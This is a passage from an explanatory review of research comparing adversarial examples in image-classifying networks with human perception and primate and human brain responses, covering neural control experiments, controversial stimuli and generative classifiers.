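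In another test, Elsayed and colleagues took pictures of neither cats nor dogs, such as a picture of an airplane, and perturbed them toward either "cat" or "dog" with a slightly larger budget of 40/255. Participants had to choose one of these two wrong answers, and they chose the target more than half the time. This result is harder to explain by the perturbation hiding parts of the image, because hiding parts of an airplane would not normally make it look more like a dog than a cat.

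Elsayed and colleagues do not claim that their images fool people who have unlimited time to look. They suggest that the brain may use the extra time to correct its first impression, through connections from later to earlier stages of vision. Alternatively, such people might be vulnerable to other perturbations that an attacker could not find using ordinary networks.

### Guessing the machine's answer

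In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess what a network had mistaken a picture for. Most of their experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. One is a golden blob that AlexNet classifies as a bagel.

Zhou and Firestone asked 200 participants to choose between AlexNet's label for an image and a random label from the same set of images. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, but they might have been matching colours, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than most other things. Zhou and Firestone therefore also offered AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Participants preferred the first choice for 71% of the images, compared with 94% when the alternative was a random label.

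In a version that displayed all 48 labels, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10% expected by chance. Results were similar when the instructions asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. People also did better than chance with patterns that look like television static, and with handwritten digits that an attack had altered.

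Many of these results count how many participants or images were above chance, which can make a slight preference look like strong agreement. In their critique *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. They attribute the remaining agreement to participants making educated guesses from a few possible answers, using superficial features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

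The bagel and pretzel test partly answers this objection, but people can still pick the better of two labels without seeing either object. The fooling images are also abstract patterns rather than slightly changed photographs. They have no obvious identity other than the network's label, so success with them is little evidence of whether people respond to a faint perturbation on a picture of a dog. The altered digits are closer to that case, but their changes often covered important parts of the digit and were clearly visible.

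### Small biases with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, with ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they wanted. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, the object itself could not decide the answer. Each of three experiments had nearly 400 participants:

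| The two versions of a photograph | Choices in the predicted direction above 50%, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 3–5 |
| Another object perturbed toward "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored | 5–7 |
| Another object perturbed toward "cat", and the same object perturbed toward "truck" | 5–7 |

Each experiment has a weakness. In the first, the network may simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other. In the second, the unmirrored perturbation distorted the picture more visibly, although a further control indicated that people were not choosing on that basis. The third rules out both explanations, because people answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. But participants had to judge, for instance, which of two pictures of an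 omelette looked more like a cat, and they may have interpreted such an odd question in different ways.

At the smallest budget, 2/255, people in the third experiment chose the predicted image 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such choices, assumes that each picture produces an impression of "cat-likeness" that varies randomly from one viewing to the next, and that the person picks the picture with the stronger impression. Under this model, a score of 52% means that the perturbations shift the average impression by 0.07 standard deviations, while a score of 85.3% means a shift of about 1.5, about twenty times as much.

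Someone who made 100 such choices would typically score between 47% and 57%, so the bias appears only when researchers combine thousands of answers. The bias also doesn't show that anyone saw a cat. People could score 52% by leaning very slightly toward the expected answer on every trial, or by noticing something useful on 4% of trials and guessing on the rest. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to classify single images directly, the participants made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

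The direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. Gaziv and colleagues' robust network altered 90% of people's answers with an average change of about 20/255 per value, which is only slightly larger than a budget of 16/255. The experiments used different images and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Gaziv and colleagues found the same contrast between standard and robust networks at equal budgets.

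Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This would mean that people are at least slightly sensitive to the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues described. But the bias could also come from robust features. An attack toward "cat" can slightly shift visible cat-like features, which is why Ilyas and colleagues needed permuted labels in their relabelling experiment. Such a shift, though too small to change what a picture shows, might be enough to produce a score of 52%.

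Another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues fits this possibility. They made perturbations with a convolutional network and an equally accurate vision transformer, then asked people which perturbed image looked more like the target category. People clearly preferred the transformer's images, in which the perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. They also tended to choose whichever perturbation contained stronger edges. This correlation was weak (0.16), so edges explain only a little of the preference, but it suggests that people were responding at least partly to faint changes in visible contours.

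## Tests with monkey and human brains

People's answers show only the outcome of visual processing. Electrodes and brain scans also measure intermediate responses, which researchers can compare with a network's internal activations. Much of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT). It is the last stage of the ventral visual stream, a series of brain regions that supports object recognition. Many IT neurons respond more strongly to some kinds of object, such as faces or hands, than to others. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues liken IT to the layer just before a network's output.

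To predict a neuron's response to an image, researchers usually leave a trained network unchanged and take a weighted sum of the activations in one of its layers:

$$\hat r_i(x) = w_i^\top f(x) + b_i.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and constant for neuron $i$. Researchers typically choose the weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. They then test the predictions on new images. The network and these regression weights together form an encoding model. Because the regression can give more weight to whichever activations improve its predictions, accurate predictions don't mean that the whole layer resembles the brain.

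### How sensitive neurons are

Guo and colleagues measured how far a small change to an image can move a neuron's response. For a recording site $i$ with response $r_i$, they define

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the site's response across ordinary photographs. A value of 1 means that the worst perturbation typically moves the response by one standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes it possible to compare a site's spikes per second with a network unit's activation.

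Nobody can compute the input gradient of a real neuron, so Guo and colleagues attacked a model of the neurons. They recorded from 21 IT sites in one monkey and started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had one output per site. They used PGD to search for the image changes that would most raise or lower each site's predicted response. The monkey then saw the original and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each, and the researchers retrained the whole model on the recorded responses. They repeated this over six days. At a perturbation budget of 1, the changes in the neurons' responses were 2.7 times as large on the sixth day as on the second.

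Neural responses vary even between two showings of the same image, and this variation could be mistaken for sensitivity to a perturbation. To avoid this mistake, Guo and colleagues counted a change in response as positive if it went in the direction the model had predicted and as negative otherwise.

Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, but units in two networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The attack on the networks was also stronger, because PGD could use their exact gradients and started from 100 random points for each image. The sensitivity measured in the monkey's neurons is a lower bound, because attacks using a better model of them could only produce larger effects.

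This result contradicts the common belief that the primate visual system is far more robust than any network. Earlier experiments missed this sensitivity because they did not search for the worst perturbation. In the same monkey, random noise and blending with another photograph had much smaller effects than the model's perturbations of equal length. Even a perturbation of length 1 affected the neurons, although it is barely noticeable and smaller than changing one pixel from black to white.

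Larger perturbations overrode the neurons' preferences for certain objects. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of length 2.5 made it respond to dog pictures as strongly as to its preferred category. The average length needed across 17 sites was 4.0. When perturbations could be up to length 10, the altered pictures produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for the sites' preferred categories. These pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category, so a neuron's preference on ordinary photographs does not reliably predict what will activate it.

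The comparison covers single sites in one monkey, each attacked separately. Recognizing an object probably depends on many neurons, and a perturbation that strongly affects one may leave most of the others unchanged. This could help explain why the 2023 behavioural experiments found people's answers harder to change than a robust network's, even though the network's units are about as robust as single neurons.

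### Shifting several neurons at once

Changing one neuron's response without affecting its neighbours is harder, because it requires a model that distinguishes between them. Gaziv and colleagues tried this in three monkeys in a 2025 study. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to natural images, usually at about ten IT sites. Overnight, they fitted a network to those responses and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed to the monkey the next day.

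They treat the population's response as a vector with one number per site. If $\Delta r$ is the change caused by a perturbation and $\hat u$ is a vector of length 1 in the intended direction, then

$$\Delta r = (\hat u^\top \Delta r)\,\hat u + \Delta r_\perp.$$

The first term is the intended effect, and $\Delta r_\perp$ is the side effect on other combinations of sites. Gaziv and colleagues searched for perturbations with a large intended effect and a small predicted side effect. They also rescaled the responses to remove correlations between sites and differences in their range.

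In one experiment, researchers altered photographs to try to increase the activity of one site at a time out of seven. Averaged over 50 photographs, the activity of three target sites rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. The first of these sites produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and an average of 514 for the altered ones. The changes were nearly imperceptible, and the activity of the other sites usually changed little.

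The researchers also targeted arbitrary combinations of ten sites. The typical intended effect was 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.5 times the side effect on a single image. Averaging over images cancelled some of the side effects and raised this ratio to almost five. Each photograph needed its own perturbation, since the model predicted that no fixed pattern would have the same effect on every image.

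The method still worked when the images changed quickly, as they do when the eyes move around a scene. The researchers showed sequences of crops from twelve smartphone photographs, with each crop shown for about 180 milliseconds. They chose eleven targets, each specifying one column of a picture of the letters "MIT". The letters were recognizable in the recorded changes, though less clear than in the model's prediction.

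The network generally predicted larger effects than the monkeys' neurons showed. Reznik and colleagues cite this study as evidence that effects designed with adversarially trained networks carry over to the primate brain. But the study focused on one network and does not show whether a standard network would have done worse.

### Equal prediction, unequal control

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to recordings from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. The two encoding models predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well. Prince and colleagues then used each model to change ten photographs in eleven graded steps, from images that should suppress a site's response to images that should enhance it.

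The table gives the average correlation between the intended and recorded responses at five sites in each monkey:

| Monkey | Images made with the robust network | Images made with the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The robust network seemed to emphasize whole face contours, while the standard one relied more on textures such as hair and fur. The researchers also created images for which the two models made opposite predictions. Wang (2025) reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that the neurons responded more when the robust model predicted an increase and less when only the standard model did.

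A larger comparison covered five macaques and ten networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The recordings came from anterior IT and two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports that most of the networks predicted responses to natural photographs similarly well, but adversarially trained ones consistently gave better control of neural responses. For some recording channels, the correlation between intended and measured responses was above 0.8. Reznik and colleagues summarize a 2026 paper by Jacob Prince and colleagues as also showing stronger neural control with adversarially trained models.

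The regression that connects a network to neurons may explain the contrast between prediction and control. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) point out that some features hardly vary among natural images. Regression therefore estimates their weights poorly, but the errors hardly affect predictions for natural images. Designing an image to activate a neuron, however, means changing the image's features in the direction of the weights, so the same errors can ruin control.

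Suppose a neuron responds only to a feature $x_1$, which has a standard deviation of 1 across natural images, while a second feature, $x_2$, has a standard deviation of 0.01. With 1,000 recordings and noise with a standard deviation of 1, ordinary regression estimates the weight of $x_2$ with a typical error of about 3. The fitted weights might then be (1, 3) instead of the true (1, 0).

| Test | Fitted model | Neuron |
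|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Correlation of more than 0.99 with the neuron's noise-free response | – |
| Move 1 unit along the fitted weights | Response rises by 3.16 | Response rises by 0.32 |
| Move 1 unit along $x_1$ | Response rises by 1 | Response rises by 1 |

The model's own perturbation mostly changes $x_2$, which the neuron ignores. Wang and colleagues found that some models that fail at control can still predict which images made by other models will work. The last row also suggests an explanation for this, since those images stay closer to natural ones, where the mistaken weight has little effect.

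This resembles the earlier Gaussian example, in which a classifier's gradient pointed mainly along a coordinate with little natural variation. Ridge regression penalizes a large weight on a faint feature, but a standard network may already have amplified that feature before the regression. Adversarial training would reduce this amplification. In the recordings, models that failed to control neurons also tended to add fine, high-frequency patterns that affected the neurons less than expected.

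Successful control therefore provides stronger evidence that a model and a neuron depend on the same image changes than good prediction does. It is not evidence that the network and the brain perform the same computation, because two systems can respond similarly to a change after processing it very differently. A control experiment also tests only changes to which the model responds, so it can miss the kind of failure that metamers reveal, where a change affects the neurons but not the model.

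### Comparisons with human brain scans

Most comparisons with human brains use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow related to brain activity. Each measurement comes from a voxel, a small volume containing a very large number of neurons. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. They studied regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes.

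The 14 standard networks they tested predicted these responses about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty then attacked the encoding models with an ℓ2 budget of 5, which a pilot experiment had suggested was too small for people to notice. The attacks greatly changed the standard models' predictions but changed the predictions of adversarially trained ResNet-50s much less. Shuffled versions of the same perturbations had little effect. Perturbations made for one standard model did not transfer to other architectures, while those made for robust models had more general effects and visibly meaningful content.

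McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that a good model of the brain should barely change its prediction when people cannot see the change in the image. The recordings by Guo and colleagues make this assumption less certain, because IT neurons in a monkey responded to much smaller perturbations. A voxel may be more stable than a neuron, since opposite changes in many neurons can cancel out. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan anyone viewing the altered images, so their study shows that the models differ but not which one would match the brain. An earlier abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI responses*, reports that adversarial training made encoding models less accurate at predicting brain activity.

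Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared how well two networks trained to recognize spoken words predict the human brain's responses to sound. One network was also trained against attacks on its cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear, with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The researchers fitted both networks to brain scans of 30 people from earlier studies. The two predicted responses to natural sounds almost equally well, but their predictions were so similar that natural sounds were a poor test of which was better.

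Skrill and colleagues therefore created a set of sounds $S$ that separated the predictions. For each voxel $i$, let $E_i^{\text{std}}$ and $E_i^{\text{rob}}$ be the responses predicted by the standard and robust models. They minimized

$$\sum_i \left( \mathrm{cov}\left(E_i^{\text{std}}(S), E_i^{\text{rob}}(S)\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m} \left[\mathrm{var}\left(E_i^{m}(S)\right) - V_i^*\right]^2 \right),$$

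where $m$ runs over the two models. The first term makes the two models' predictions uncorrelated. The second pushes the variance of each model's predictions toward a high target $V_i^*$, so that the brain responses should stand out from the scanner's noise. The resulting sounds included speech-like tones and clouds of noise.

Six new people then listened to natural and synthesized sounds in the scanner. The standard model's predictions for the synthesized sounds had almost no correlation with the measured responses. The robust model predicted responses to the synthesized sounds slightly better than responses to natural ones, probably because the synthesized sounds produced more varied responses. *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) reports the robust model's advantage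 over the standard one in every region of the auditory cortex tested.

The procedure treats the two models alike, so it did not predetermine which one would fail. But it concentrates on sounds unlike those people normally hear, where the standard model's predictions could change without a matching change in the brain. The result shows that adversarial training helps an encoding model generalize beyond natural sounds, without making it noticeably better on natural sounds.

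### Making networks more like the brain

If robust networks are better models of neurons, making a network more brain-like might also make it more robust. Guo and colleagues question this strategy because the neurons they tested were no more robust than units in existing robust networks. But those neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network, so making a standard network more like them could still improve its robustness.

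In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues placed a fixed simulation of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, at the front of standard networks. The simulation included filters for edges at different orientations and random variation like that in neurons. These networks were more robust to small perturbations than the standard ones.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) examined how randomness in a network's responses contributes to robustness. Each time such a network processes an image, it produces a slightly different representation, so one image corresponds to a cloud of points. If the clouds for an original image and its attacked version overlap, later layers cannot reliably tell the two apart. But more noise can also make the clouds for different objects overlap, which lowers standard accuracy. The study also found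 that randomness made networks for hearing more robust. This benefit comes from a general property of noise, so the network does not need to recognize objects the way the brain does.

Researchers can also train a network to match recorded brain activity. In 2022 Dapello and colleagues trained networks to classify images and reproduce responses from macaque IT at the same time, which improved the networks' robustness and their agreement with human behaviour. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer* (2022) reported that matching monkey visual cortex improved both robustness and classification accuracy, which usually falls when networks are trained to be more robust.

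In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) investigated why such training works. They studied networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and match activity from one of seven human visual areas. Matching later areas produced more robustness than matching earlier ones. This benefit disappeared when the training targets were random noise, or when each image was paired with the brain's response to a different image. The gain therefore depends on the information brain responses carry about the images.

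One possible explanation is that brain activity teaches a network to rely less on fine detail. Shao and colleagues measured how much of the energy in each network's adversarial perturbations lay in different spatial-frequency bands, from broad patterns to fine ones. They treat a larger share in a band as a sign that the network relies on it more. They then correlated these shares with robustness across the networks:

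| Band, in cycles across the image | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

Earlier work found that people's object recognition depends heavily on the 28–56 band, called the human channel. The correlations seem to suggest that brain-guided networks become robust by relying on that band and on the broadest patterns. But each correlation covers only about ten networks, and the change in frequencies could result from learning more brain-like features.

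To test for a causal effect, Shao and colleagues trained other networks to prefer particular frequency bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that scrambled the arrangement of patterns outside the chosen band. A preference for the human channel did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. A preference for low frequencies improved it modestly, although it changed the networks' use of frequencies much more than brain guidance had.

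The frequency-trained networks also became only slightly more similar to the brain, if at all, in how they represented differences between images. Shao and colleagues conclude that changes in spatial frequency are probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, and that the main source of the added robustness is still unknown.

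## Images on which robust models disagree with people

Image changes designed with robust networks affect people and neurons, so the network and the brain must respond to some of the same features. The network could still place the boundary between two categories in a different place than people do. Researchers can test this with controversial stimuli, which are images that two models confidently classify differently. If one model classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, at most one can match human judgement.

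Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte argue in *Controversial stimuli* (2020) that ordinary test images are poor at distinguishing accurate models, because such models mostly classify them the same way. Suppose owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network that learned to tell the cameras apart would accurately classify the photographs as pets or wild animals without recognizing the animals as people do.

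An adversarial attack relies on the assumption that the perturbation leaves the object unchanged, which isn't always true even within the usual size limits. Controversial stimuli don't require this assumption, because the two models disagree about the image and at least one of them must be wrong whatever it shows.

### Small images

To make model A answer $a$ and model B answer $b$, Golan and colleagues maximized

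$$c(x) = \min\left\{p_A(a|x),\; 1-p_A(b|x),\; p_B(b|x),\; 1-p_B(a|x)\right\}.$$

Here $p_A(a|x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains class $a$, according to model A. They adapted the models so that an image could contain several classes or none, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. If A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "3", while B gives 0.8 to "3" and 0.3 to "7", the score is 0.7. They started from random noise, followed the gradient of this score, and looked for images that scored at least 0.75.

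In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. In the second, two groups of 30 people did the same for the CIFAR-10 classes. Pairs of standard models usually produced images that looked meaningless to people. When one of the two models was adversarially trained, people tended to agree with that model. But Reznik and colleagues point out that pairs of robust models often produced unrecognizable images too.

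Both models are overconfident on unrecognizable images, but this is weak evidence about category boundaries, because classifiers are trained to tell objects such as horses and cats apart and not to detect that an image contains no object. Images in which people do see something would provide a better test.

### Searching a generator for disagreements

Reznik and colleagues looked for such images among the outputs of the image generator BigGAN, which turns 128 random numbers and a list of class weights into a picture. The search varied those 128 numbers and two more, which set the mixture of the two target classes. It minimized

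$$-\log f_1(A|x) - \log f_2(B|x),$$

which is low only if the first classifier gives class A a high probability and the second does the same for class B. An evolutionary algorithm generated 22 candidates at a time, scored them, and shifted its next candidates toward the best ones, for up to 500 rounds. Because it used no gradients, a model with uninformative gradients could not escape the search.

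The classifiers were a ResNet-101, a ConvNeXt-L, a ViT-B and a Swin-L, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The four models form six pairs, and eight classes, including "lion", "golden retriever" and "race car", give 56 ways to assign a different class to each model in a pair. Reznik and colleagues ran the search eight times for every combination of model pair and class assignment (2,688 runs, plus extra runs for a few combinations) and kept the three most controversial images for each combination. The resulting 1,008 images contained object-like forms, some easy to recognize and others ambiguous.

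Sixty people each judged 168 of these images with no time limit, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Reznik and colleagues first scored each model on the images designed to make it disagree with another model:

| Model | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
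| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

None of these scores differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance. People were not guessing, however, since the majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. This range is a lower estimate of the noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given how much people disagree.

Agreement was no better on images where all ten people gave the same answer, which the models matched between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. On a measure that also took confidence into account, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L showed a weak relationship with human judgement, and the other two models showed no statistically clear relationship.

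### Why robustness permits the disagreement

Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within the perturbation budget around its training images. Suppose images lie along a line, with all photographs of one class at 0 and all of the other at 10, and the budget is 1. A classifier with its boundary anywhere between 1 and 9 has perfect standard and robust accuracy. If people put the boundary at 5, one perfectly robust model can put it at 3 and another at 7.

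The gap between the perturbation budget and the distance from one image to another is even larger for real images. A change of 4/255 to every value of a typical ImageNet input has an ℓ2 length of about 6, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Robust accuracy is almost no guide to how a model classifies images in that gap, where a mixture of two BigGAN classes may lie. Golan and colleagues had already made this argument in 2020, describing robustness within a budget as a simple substitute for the agreement with people about what an image shows that researchers really want.

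### Whether the search forced the result

The two models targeted by an image always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other. The average of the four scores in the table therefore had to be about 50%, but the individual scores could have differed widely. In the example with the line, suppose one model puts its boundary at 5, as people do, and the other puts it at 7. The models would disagree only on images between 5 and 7, and people would always agree with the first model on those images.

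Reznik and colleagues checked this with a simulation. They replaced the participants' answers with simulated ones based on one of the four models' predictions, adding enough variability to reproduce the disagreement among real people. That model scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images designed to target it, while the other three would have averaged about 38%. So a model with human category boundaries could have done well, but none of the four did well against the participants' real answers.

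The scores don't measure how large the models' errors are. If the boundaries are at 3 and 7, people agree with each model on half of the images between them. The same would be true if the boundaries were at 4.9 and 5.1, although both models would then be almost perfect and there would be fewer images for the search to find.

### Models that the search did not target

Targeting a model also makes the comparison with people unfair, because nobody can target a person in the same way. Reznik and colleagues therefore tested each model on images made with the other three, and agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the original failure was evidently specific to the targeted model, as Feather and colleagues had found with metamers.

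They also tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench, excluding any closely related to the four that had generated the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. (The majority answer predicts a person's answer better than another individual's does, because individual quirks cancel out.) The models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't all draw the boundaries in the same alternative way.

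This comparison is fairer, but it may still exaggerate the gap. The search selected images for disagreement among robust models, not among people, and the 17 models are robust models with similar architectures and training. The 14-point difference therefore applies to this set of images and could be smaller on ordinary photographs.

Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with standard accuracy, robust accuracy or size. But 17 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and all of them were fairly robust, with accuracies between about 42% and 64% under a 100-step PGD attack. Because the experiment included no standard models, it can't show whether adversarial training improves agreement. The results of Golan and colleagues on smaller images suggest that it does.

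The models all used one kind of budget, and networks trained with an ℓ2 budget might behave differently. The images covered just eight of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and people had to choose one of two labels even if neither seemed right. The forced choice probably matters less when people were certain, and on those judgements the four targeted models still scored between 48.0% and 52.6%.

### Generative classifiers

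Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn only the probability of each label given an image, $p(y|x)$. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is for each class, $p(x|y)$. If all classes are equally common, it then uses Bayes' rule to select the class for which the image is most probable. Learning what horses look like could constrain a generative classifier on images where a discriminative one only has to choose some label.

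Golan and colleagues' MNIST experiment included a generative model, which has a separate image generator for each digit and picks the digit whose generator best accounts for the picture. It predicted people's ratings better than any other model in the experiment. When it was paired with a standard model, the controversial image was almost always a recognizable digit, and people agreed with the generative model. Ten standard networks, one per digit, did not have the same advantage, so using a separate network for each digit doesn't explain the advantage on its own.

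That model does not work well on CIFAR-10, so Golan and colleagues used a joint energy model there, which combines both kinds of training. This model uses the overall level of its class scores $f_y(x)$, which an ordinary classifier ignores, to estimate how probable an image is:

$$p(x) \propto \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}.$$

Training raises this quantity for real images relative to images the model generates. The joint energy model predicted people's ratings best overall, followed by the adversarially trained models, but it had no significant advantage over them on the controversial images alone. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

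In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested much larger models by turning text-to-image systems into classifiers. With a diffusion model such as Imagen, they add noise to a picture and have the model remove it using a different prompt for each class, such as "A bad photo of a dog". The predicted class is the one whose prompt gives the reconstruction closest to the original picture, averaged over different amounts of noise.

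The comparison used 17 sets of distorted or stylized images that people had already classified. Shape bias is measured on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. It is the share of answers that name the shape, among those that name either the shape or the texture. Error consistency measures whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same images, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

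| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (generative) | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (generative) | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti (generative) | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

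People have an average shape bias of 96%, so the generative models came closest on that measure, but only Imagen stood out in error consistency. In the last row, adding diffusion-style noise greatly increased the ResNet's shape bias but made its mistakes less like those of people.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for Imagen's result. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. Shrinking a CLIP model's input in the same way raised its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the images instead raised it to 0.37, well above Imagen's score, with no generative training. Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring helps because human vision also loses fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds, as it did in these tests.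 Stable Diffusion and Parti used larger images, so shrinking can't explain their high shape bias in the same way, but their error consistency was no better than CLIP's.

These systems also differ in size, training data and architecture. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) removed those differences by training joint energy models that varied only in the weight given to the generative and discriminative objectives. Across six comparisons with people, including judgements of similarity, gloss and ambiguous photographs, the best model always used a mixture of the two. Only two of the eleven settings were purely generative or purely discriminative, so a mixture would be best in all six comparisons about 30% of the time if the best setting were random. The best settings also clustered around the middle of the range, which is better evidence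 for a mixture.

Generative training may also reduce reliance on misleading correlations. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that a diffusion classifier trained on photographs of faces relied less on the link between hair colour and gender as training continued. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether such training would also move category boundaries closer to people's on images like BigGAN's mixtures.

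## What the findings show about machine and human concepts

If networks and people draw category boundaries in different places, they may not share the categories at all. One argument for this is that standard networks rely on non-robust features, which are real regularities in photographs that people cannot use. A standard network's category "cat" therefore rests at least partly on something other than the human concept of a cat.

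Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. They call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric" phenomenon because people decide which changes to an image shouldn't matter, and ordinary training doesn't teach a network to ignore those changes.

In a blog post about the paper, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate this with a story. The Nets are aliens on the planet Erm whose social rank depends on sorting tiny pictures from a secret collection, See-Far, into ten categories. (The names play on neural networks, empirical risk minimization, which is the technical name for ordinary training, and CIFAR.) The Nets are otherwise blind, and the pictures mean nothing to them. They learn which patterns predict which category and give the best ones names, such as "gab" for a pattern that indicates a 4. One day they find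 a human paper in which a figure of an adversarial example shows a picture of a 2, a faint pattern, and their sum, which is still labeled a 2. The Nets see a 2, a gab and an obvious 4, and wonder what other useful patterns humans have missed.

The labels in CIFAR-10 record what people saw in each photograph. By that standard, a picture of a dog with a faint cat pattern is a dog, and a network that answers "cat" is wrong, however well the pattern predicts cats in other pictures. The story that makes the network's answer look reasonable leaves out where the categories came from.

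### Whether networks rely on the patterns

The relabelling experiments did not establish how much a standard network depends on non-robust features when the whole object is visible. The adversarial examples that Nakkiran built to exploit the peculiarities of a single network provide no evidence about its categories.

Gorton and Lewis's superposition account is a more serious challenge. The overlapping features that an attack activates could all be ones that people also use, such as fur or a striped texture. The network's mistakes would then come from a faulty way of storing familiar features and would not reveal an alien category.

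It is still likely that standard networks rely partly on faint patterns, because Yin and colleagues trained accurate networks on little else, using photographs without adversarial changes. The evidence supports the first premise if it means that these patterns contribute to a standard network's answers, but doesn't show that they contribute most.

### Whether the patterns belong to the object

A pattern can predict a label without being a property of the thing in the picture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) called for a theory of the artefacts of deep learning, and a journal article of the same year develops the idea. Buckner, a philosopher, observes that critics treat non-robust features as noise, while defenders treat them as real patterns in the data. He suggests that some may be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument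 interacts with the world.

A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. The drop is regular and informative, but a listener who concludes that the horn changed its note is mistaken. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the same drop to estimate the train's speed.

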